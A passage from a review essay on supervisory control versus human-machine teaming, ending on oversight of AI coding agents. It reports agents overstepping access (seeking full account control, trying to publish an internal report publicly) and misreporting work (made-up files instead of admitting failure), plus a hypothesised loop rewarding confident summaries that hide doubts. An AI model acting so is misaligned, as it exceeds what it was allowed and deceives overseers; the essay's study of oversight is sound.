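The criticism is too strong. Tsamados and colleagues' own list of a supervisor's roles begins with planning and teaching, and both shape what a machine does before anything goes wrong. An operator who taught SUPERMAN to remove a nut determined nearly everything it did. "Negative control" better describes the Patriot crews, who were left mainly to monitor a system and stop it. It also describes the middle of most supervised jobs, when the machine has started and the supervisor has little to do until it finishes or fails. The naval analyst helped during this period.

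Frequent help can also be a form of supervision. An analyst who gives the system a new instruction every few minutes, and lets it work by itself in between, is still exercising supervisory control in the broad sense, with a faster outer loop. This arrangement differs in that the system prompts the analyst for help and adjusts to the response.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also broaden control by spreading it over time and among several people. They cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political choice to go to war to the attack itself. Prior control means settling a question before it arises, and real-time control means settling it as it arises. A commander who writes rules the week before has time to think but cannot know exactly what will happen. An operator deciding in real time knows more about the situation but may have only seconds. Van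 Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for late adjustments.

They do not reject supervision, but their account implies that a lone supervisor watching a screen cannot keep an advanced weapon under meaningful control. Control has to come from the whole team, including the people who planned the mission and designed the machine. They recommend that person and machine work as a team and that the division of tasks change with circumstances, but they insist that the machine make no moral decisions. On the matters they care about most, the person has authority over the machine, as a manager has over staff.

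### Tools or teammates

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as separate quantities, whereas on Sheridan and Verplank's scale each step that gives more to the computer leaves less to the person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override either setting. Shneiderman accepts that some situations call for full control by the person or by the computer, as with an airbag, which has to inflate faster than a person could trigger it.

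Shneiderman wants people to stop describing machines as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and to speak of powerful tools and remotely operated devices. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of ideas about working with AI, contrasts this position with Licklider's hope for a computer colleague. A teammate shares in decisions, so it becomes unclear who is responsible for them. Thinking of machines as teammates also encourages designers to imitate human sociability, and users to trust the machine too much or too little. A designer who thinks of the machine as a tool is more likely to make it predictable and leave its user in control.

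In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility. He mentions the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Software on both aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The crashes are a good argument against hidden automation, but not for designing machines as tools rather than teammates. Johnson and colleagues would also object to this software, because the pilots could neither observe it properly nor easily redirect it.

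There is some evidence that the word "teammate" causes confusion about responsibility. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports what designers and software developers said about working with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many hesitated when they thought of a model as a teammate, because they found it harder to justify decisions or to tell who was responsible for an error. One researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

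Other people may be more certain about who is responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compared a person working with an AI to a person working with another human. Participants assigned more responsibility to the person whose partner was an AI. They also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human partner, but this did not explain the difference. If the responsibility finding and the earlier one both hold more widely, people who work with AI teammates may be unsure how much of the outcome is theirs while others hold them more responsible for it.

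These findings support Shneiderman's concern about responsibility, but they are more relevant to what designers call a machine than to how they build it. A company can sell a program as a teammate or as a tool whether or not it gives warnings, requests input, explains its actions or adjusts its behaviour. The objections to the teammate metaphor therefore do not apply to most of coactive design, provided that the design makes clear who decides.

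### What each side concedes

Tsamados and colleagues favour teaming, but they concede that control is not central to research on teaming. Most of that research is about performance, and better performance can leave the person with less control. If a person and a more accurate machine settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they would be right more often if the person always followed the machine instead. But the person would then have no influence over the pair's decisions, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss that loss.

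They also concede that human–machine teams have been tested very little outside laboratories, and that researchers lack clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully. They accept, too, that supervision might return as the main approach if developers move to AI systems that are easier to explain and predict. Their case for teaming therefore depends partly on a forecast about technology, much as the case for supervision depended on the limits of machines in 1978.

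Defenders of human control have also made some concessions. The designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* found it useful to treat a model as a teammate for brainstorming and early design work, where nothing was settled and a person clearly kept the final judgement. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns military AI, goes further and rejects the view that opaque and unpredictable systems are "simply machines". It also criticises the centaur, a popular model of teaming that treats person and AI as a single creature. That model has been useful, but it doesn't fully account for an AI that carries out processes independently, or for people's duty to manage it with care. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* proposes thinking of people as handlers instead. A dog, for example, can act on its own and notice things its handler cannot, but the handler is still responsible for what it does.

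Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, concedes less. She wrote *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* (2026), a chapter based on a talk from May 2025, to persuade NATO members that they can keep AI under human control. According to the Hertie School's summary (2026), the chapter concludes that AI in international security must follow ethical rules and that people must create and safeguard those rules. Bryson and Theodorou (2019) had argued that the legal and technical problems of control were already fairly well understood, and that the real difficulty was finding the social and political will to hold people accountable.

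No design can make up for an organisation that refuses to say who is responsible. But accountability will not make a tired operator notice a rare failure, or give a Patriot missile crew more than a minute to decide. Rules that people write in advance are a form of prior control, but somebody still has to find out when a machine has broken them.

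## What experiments show about supervision, teaming and synergy

Supporters of teaming justify it mainly by the results they expect. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, give the usual rationale that a person and an autonomous machine may do better as a team than either would alone, especially in very uncertain situations. Their classic example is chess, where novices teamed with a computer can outplay masters. But a novice could beat a master just by playing whatever a strong program suggests, so the example shows synergy only if the pair also beats the program on its own.

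Even then, it would not show that the two should work as a team. Whether a pair beats its better member is a separate question from whether a teaming design beats a supervisory one. Suppose a machine alone gets 85% of cases right, a supervised machine 80%, and the same person and machine working as a team 83%. Teaming is then better than supervision, but the machine should work alone. If supervision and teaming both reached 90%, there would be synergy but no reason to prefer teaming.

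### Pairs against their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, those that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers covered 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes.

An effect size puts results from different scales into a common unit. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*:

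*g* = *J* × (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. *J* corrects for the way small samples exaggerate differences, and is slightly below 1 (about 0.98 for two groups of 20). If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

The pairs scored higher than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but lower than the better of the person and the AI, with an average *g* of −0.23. On the 10-point scale, a typical pair would be about 6 points above the person and 2 points below the better of the two. The pairs therefore showed augmentation but not synergy. An employer who cared only about the measured results would have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, provided the employer knew in advance which was better at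 the task.

The experiments' results varied much more than chance would explain. The table shows how the team's performance, compared with that of its better member, varied with the task and the relative strength of the two members. Each confidence interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data.

| Experiments | Average *g* against the better member | 95% confidence interval |
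|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks is uncertain because the estimate is based on 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. But the difference between creative tasks and choosing tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a report or making a picture combines parts that need inspiration with routine ones, so the AI can take over the routine parts. In most of the choosing tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

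More than 95% of the systems studied used that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average *g* was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to conclude much.

Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help. SUPERMAN would not have qualified, because its operator had to find the nut. Their average therefore applies to work that either party could do alone, where an employer can choose between them.

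### Correcting more than you spoil

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. Two of the tasks had opposite results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A calculation that assumes human and AI errors were independent fits this. When only one of the two had the right answer, people judging hotel reviews picked it about 60% of the time, and needed 69% to match the AI alone. People classifying birds picked it about 86% of the time, and needed only 61% to match their own unaided score. Real errors probably overlapped, so these figures are rough.

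The same point can be put as a condition. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *d* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair beats the AI only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *d*

If an AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, or accuracy will fall. The required ratio is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate and 99 when it is 99% accurate.

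In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for synergy and similarly conclude that it depends on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors. In their data, they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which people may correct the AI less when it is much stronger than they are. They add that synergy is still possible with some automation bias, as long as the person and the AI tend to make different errors.

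### Newer estimates

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, meaning that it classified or predicted things and did not produce text or images. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new experiments, read them, extract the numbers and update the analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results as of 26 October 2026, for generative AI only:

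| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Average *g* against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Average *g* against the better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the better member | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The two sets have few papers in common, so the newer result is close to an independent replication. It does not show that the loss has grown, because the intervals overlap a good deal and the newer estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

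The new analysis contains 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, come with a measurement of the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the results therefore cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI's performance.

Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had too few such experiments to tell. For designers, the finding is still a possibility to test, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

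AI agents carried out this meta-analysis, so the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers. In another 30 papers, it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small but reassuring, as is the agreement with the 2024 result, which people produced by hand. A greater limitation is that the system accepts only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments tested models well behind the current ones.

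*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

One trial with written cases cannot represent clinical work, and there is little wider evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the model alone. The pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy drew on two studies, and its interval ran from less than a tenth of the unaided rate to more than 30 times it, which is too wide to show whether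 working with a model helps.

### Feedback and conversation

Some researchers think the experiments underestimate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical experiment, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

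Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues compared these with the rest:

| | With feedback, average *g* against the better member | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people had no feedback, perhaps because a plausible explanation is persuasive whether or not the answer is right. With feedback, people can learn which explanations to believe. But the intervals for both positive figures include zero, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes. No experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about the feedback experiments may explain the difference.

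If feedback helps, it will help some supervisors more than others. Someone who checks an AI's forecasts every day soon finds out which were wrong, while someone who supervises a machine that fails once in several years gets almost no feedback about failures.

The format of the advice may matter as well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, got 39%.

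With GPT-4o, people's accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pairs beat both people alone and the model alone. With the weaker model it rose by 16 points, even though that model was less accurate than the average person. People also improved on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers. With GPT-4o, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions, and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

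Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment with 1,621 participants. Those who worked with an AI saw its advice and explanation but could not reply. On average, these pairs also did better than either the person or the AI alone. But whenever the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working alone. The pairs achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew whether to choose the person's answer or the AI's. On one of the three tasks, a logic test, their advantage over the better member disappeared once Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the particular questions used.

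This is the best evidence so far that a two-way exchange can produce something that one-way advice does not. But the two experiments used different questions and AI systems as well as different formats, so they are not a clean test of the format. People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann interpret this to mean that people adapt to the model but it does not yet adapt to them, which falls short of coactive design.

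A result of this kind can also mislead if it comes only from averages. For example, one person might score 90% alone, another 50%, and an AI 75%. If the first person ignores the AI and the second copies it, they score 90% and 75%. Their average of 82.5% is higher than both their average without the AI (70%) and the AI's own score, but neither pair of person and AI did better than its stronger member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) calls this a selection effect and distinguishes it from true synergy. A manager could get the same 82.5% by letting the first person work alone and giving the second person's work to the AI.

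### Supervision against teaming

These findings don't settle whether teaming is better than supervision. In nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, an AI gave advice and a person decided. The AI was not running anything, so the person was not a supervisor in Ferrell and Sheridan's sense, and the two were not adjusting to each other as teammates would.

A 2019 experiment compared the two arrangements. Twenty-four people each managed several simulated uncrewed vehicles defending a base, and shared the work with a partner. Some worked with another person and the rest with an autonomous program. In the supervisory arrangement, the operator directed how tasks were divided, while in the teaming arrangement the partners' roles determined the division. Everyone completed four 30-minute trials, which covered both arrangements in simpler and more complex missions.

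The teaming arrangement improved performance on every measure and lowered operators' workload. Because each person tried both arrangements, differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. The reason might be that delegating is itself work. An operator who does not have to hand out each task has more time for the vehicles, whether or not the partner adapts to anything. The result supports clear roles more directly than it supports the mutual adjustment that Johnson and colleagues have in mind.

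Performance did not differ between human and machine partners, but this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent. If the 24 people formed two equal groups, a standard test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Pairs of people did communicate more, and operators rated human partners higher for trust and reliability.

In a related experiment, 28 military personnel carried out ten missions, some with a system that prompted them to switch tasks and let them reallocate work flexibly. With the system, they performed better relative to their effort, although the benefit varied between roles and teams. This gives some support to changing the division of work as conditions change. But the experiment compared having the system with not having it, so it does not show that teaming is better than supervision.

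### Who controls the triage

Designers may want more than performance. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how the design of a team affects a person's control over moral decisions. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for Covid patients.

Twenty-one people with no medical background played a physician who had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and patients arrived quickly. Each participant first did the job alone and then, in random order, under three designs:

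- The software gave information and advice, and the person decided.
- The person assigned some of the patients to the software and handled the others.
- The person instructed the software in advance, and it then dealt with all the patients by itself.

Before the last two designs, the researchers asked each participant whether age, gender, marital status or profession should affect who gets a bed, and built the answers into that participant's software.

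The researchers measured control in three ways. For subjective control, participants rated how much control they felt and looked back at four of their decisions. For normative control, the researchers counted how many decisions complied with ethical guidelines, as a triage expert interpreted them. For moral control, they compared each decision with the participant's own stated values. If a participant had said married patients should have priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0, and home −1.

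Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and complied better with the guidelines under the first two designs than when the software worked alone. When it worked alone, they reported a lower moral load, meaning they felt less burdened by the choices. An employer might welcome that as relief for a stressed doctor, but it could also mean the doctor feels less responsible, as Tsamados and colleagues would expect.

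The third design is the closest to classic supervisory control, but the second also involves delegating, and it kept people in control. The experiment is therefore evidence against handing over every moral decision, not against supervision itself. The software may also have contributed to the result. It reduced a participant's values to a few questions about social factors, and a program with a better model of the guidelines might have complied with them better under the same design. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure of control, since a team can follow the guidelines by luck.

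They built the simulation to test their measures and warn against drawing final conclusions about real hospitals from it. The method is the useful part for designers, because someone who compared only the number of surviving patients would not notice that the physician had lost control of who received a bed.

### Failures too rare for a short experiment

Most research on teaming is similarly removed from real work. A review by O'Neill and colleagues, also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found 76 empirical articles in which people and autonomous agents worked interdependently towards a common goal. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of these studies took place in laboratories and have limited application to the real world. The main variables were the agent's characteristics, the team's composition, the task, individual differences between people,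 training and communication, and did not include a direct comparison with supervision.

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give everyone the same mission and change only the division of tasks, which no airline or army could do. But laboratory experiments are poorly suited to studying rare failures, where supervision is weakest. The 24 operators in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment spent a combined 48 hours at the controls. If a system like theirs failed once in 1,000 hours, the whole experiment would have about a 5% chance of including even one failure.

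Experimenters can stage failures. One research group exposed teams flying a simulated aircraft to automation failures, failures of the autonomous teammate and cyberattacks. But people who experience several failures in an afternoon come to expect them, unlike a supervisor whose machine has worked reliably for years.

Alternatively, an experimenter can let each person get used to a reliable machine and then stage a single surprise failure. This gives only one result per person, so it takes many people. If 50% of supervisors and 70% of people teamed with the machine would catch the failure, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas the triage experiment had 21 participants in total.

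The outcome of such an experiment is uncertain. A machine that often asks for help might keep its partner aware of the situation and in practice. The partner might also come to trust the machine so much that they stop checking it. If the trade-off that Onnasch's group found for automation also applies here, the arrangement that performs best in a half-hour trial may not be the one that performs best when the machine breaks down.

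## Supervising AI agents

Programmers now supervise software agents much as Ferrell and Sheridan's operator supervised a mechanical arm. For example, a programmer might type "the site keeps logging customers out, please fix it". A coding agent, an AI agent that writes software, then searches the program, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. This meets the strict definition of supervisory control, except that there are no physical sensors or motors. The programmer gives occasional instructions, and the agent closes an inner loop in which the tests act as the sensor and the edits as the correction.

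This loop is less dependable than an autopilot's because nobody has defined its target exactly. An autopilot compares the aircraft's height with the height the pilot wants, such as 10,000 feet. An agent told to "fix it" has no such number to measure against, so it has to interpret the goal, and the tests check only part of that goal. If the agent solves the problem by removing a security time limit, every test may pass even though the site is less secure.

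Sheridan's five roles still describe the programmer's work:

| Role | Pilot with an autopilot | Programmer with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses a height and a route | Decides what to change, and splits it into small jobs |
| Teaching | Sets the knobs | Writes the request, and a file of standing instructions about the project |
| Monitoring | Watches the instruments | Reads the agent's log while it works |
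| Intervening | Disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand | Stops the agent, then corrects it or writes the code |
| Learning | Asks for a gentler climb next time | Adds a rule to the standing instructions |

An autopilot's mistakes affect the flight at once, but a programmer can usually hold back code an agent has written until somebody has checked it. When an agent sends emails, makes payments or deletes records, its actions take effect immediately unless its designer adds a pause for checking.

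At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, programming has largely turned into supervision, with engineers increasingly directing and reviewing the work instead of writing each line. In an October 2026 filing for its share offering, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

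An AI agent can write most of the code without making most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI models to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

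The supervisor's knowledge still mattered. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have looked more expert partly because their sessions went well.

### How developers oversee their agents

These figures don't measure what people do to keep an agent on course. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight work.

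**Prior control** means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file that explained the project to the agent, and called it "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings.

**Co-planning** means working out a plan with the agent and breaking the job into small pieces. The developers questioned the agent's proposals, and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One gave the example of adding a break at T to a program for a journey from X to Y. The agent may add T as another point on the route, when the program needs a new setting for how long the break lasts. Plain language made it easy to give an instruction but not a complete one, the paradox that McCandlish's report described in 1967.

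Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, although some noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people skipped monitoring because they gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

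Most of the discussion was about later review. Developers checked code most carefully when it had to fit into an existing system. One read every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Each correction also meant more reviewing, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault.

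Developers took four shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

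Tests can be a good shortcut for checking an agent's code if a person has made sure that they cover what the software is for. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. But agreement is less reassuring when agents make the same errors, and models trained on similar text may share many of them.

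The study is better evidence of what oversight involves than of how well it works. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the four categories partly reflect the interview questions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents did shorter jobs. Skipping live monitoring makes sense for a two-minute job but is riskier when the agent works all afternoon.

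### What users approve and what they stop

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action that might do harm. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not by itself prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 should be refused.

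Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the research on people who monitor for rare real signals among many harmless ones.

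An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point. The testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than programmers protecting their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and was arguing for replacing most permission requests with the automated check. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

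People are more attentive to larger questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of them had probably just changed their minds, so this figure doesn't measure how often users caught errors. But it suggests that supervisors do better to review a few plans than hundreds of commands.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. By around 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and let the agent run until something looks wrong. On Feng and colleagues' scale, they move from approver towards observer.

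Growing trust is only one possible reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may just have taken time to choose the settings they preferred. The figures also don't show how many runs people should have interrupted but didn't.

### Five challenges, two years on

In 2024 Tsamados and colleagues gave five reasons why supervision is a poor fit for AI systems built on foundation models. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and some of these reasons remain more convincing than others.

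The first problem is speed and scale. These systems process more data, faster, than a person can follow, and the problem has grown. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives a figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. The company's filing also shows that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who could check a day's code in ten minutes in 2024 would now need over seven and a half hours at the same reading speed, so the engineer has to check a selection or leave much of the checking to other software.

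The second challenge is that a model may not recognise a task it cannot do, or may not tell anyone when it does. This is still partly true, although agents now often ask the user when they are stuck. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not finish a job produced unsupported results or made-up files instead of reporting the failure. A supervisor who relies on the agent to ask for help will not hear about those cases.

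The third challenge, unpredictable behaviour, also remains. A supervisor who does not know what an agent normally does will find it hard to recognise abnormal behaviour. In one case at Anthropic, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. The automated check stopped both attempts. A list of forbidden commands might not have covered these actions, because each would have achieved the immediate goal.

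The 2024 argument by Tsamados and colleagues is partly out of date. They thought greater automation had made these systems more dependent on people, who had to keep prompting them and verify each output. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. People still need to guide such an agent, but much less often.

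The fourth challenge is to design an interface that gives the supervisor enough information without swamping them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for the relevant features in 63 public sources about agents, most of them research papers:

| What the source made clear | Sources, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent acts through its tools | 40 |
| What record it leaves of its actions | 37 |
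| Where somebody can check or stop it before it acts | 6 |
| Whether the check on its work is independent | 4 |
| How to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that described agents in detail, so their sample does not represent all agents, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Even so, the counts suggest that developers have paid more attention to recording agents' actions than to helping people prevent or reverse them.

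The last challenge is that people may lose their sense of control over the outcome, and with it their sense of responsibility. The evidence is weakest for this challenge. Several of the interviewed developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked, but people in Anthropic's data still made most of the decisions about what to do. Neither study measured whether people felt responsible. Someone who chooses the goal may well feel responsible for the result without writing any of the code, but that could change if agents also take over the planning.

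All five challenges make it harder to watch an agent and step in at the right moment. They interfere much less with planning, teaching and learning, which happen before and after the run and at the supervisor's own pace.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues, in their position paper of August 2026, argue that the supervisor deteriorates as well. They extend Bainbridge's account of skill loss to agents and put the claim in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning runs as follows:

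1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work.
2. The agent produces more than anyone can read and keeps asking for approval.
3. People tire, approve things quickly and leave more of the thinking to the agent.
4. They get less practice at the work, so their judgement and knowledge decline.
5. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, which may favour agents whose work is easy to approve.

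The fifth step goes beyond Bainbridge, because an autopilot does not change when its pilot is tired. Suppose two versions of an agent do the same faulty work, but one lists its doubts and the other gives a short, confident summary. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve the second. If the developer counts approval as success, training will make confident summaries more common, and the next reviewer will be less likely to find the fault. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

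Their evidence for the earlier steps is uneven. They rely partly on the interviews with 17 developers, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the papers are not independent. They also cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred models that flattered them. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may reflect less effort rather than lost ability.

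In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests mounted up, which supports the third step. The test cannot support the fourth, that programmers lose the skill to judge code, because people may have missed commands through tiredness, which a night's sleep can cure, rather than a lasting loss of skill. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test the same people without an agent over months or years.

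One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that somebody must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. But people do learn something, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new ones, though this doesn't show whether they interrupt it at the right moments.

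Others think the difficulty is a lack of good tools and that better explanations and records would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that an explanation may make them trust a bad answer more. A display also cannot give a supervisor more time or a reason to say no.

The third objection is that developers will make agents so reliable that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this is a hope about future systems, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They are right that agents must become reliable before people stop overseeing them. If agents do become more reliable, the improvement may outweigh the decline in overseers' skills, as it can for the operators Bainbridge describes.

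They recommend using several remedies together. The user could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent could present a finished piece of work for review as a whole, and stop for approval only before actions with serious consequences. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs, have them do some work without AI, and make sure whoever approves the work does not gain from approving it.

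Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This would measure the reviewer's attention, and the practice might improve it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could misuse the results to judge staff.

### Rules and escalation set in advance

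Another response is to depend less on watching the agent. In September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues proposed in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people do more of their overseeing before the agent acts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her email, answering routine messages and arranging or declining dozens of meetings.

Over a week, the agent declines several requests from students. Each refusal is reasonable, because the students asked at short notice and the time was already taken. But together the refusals leave the students without supervision, which the group's head would never have wanted. She would have little use for the agent if she approved every message, but if she only reviewed the month's figures, she would discover the problem after the students had gone without help.

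Baum and colleagues want her to write what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the email agent it might include:

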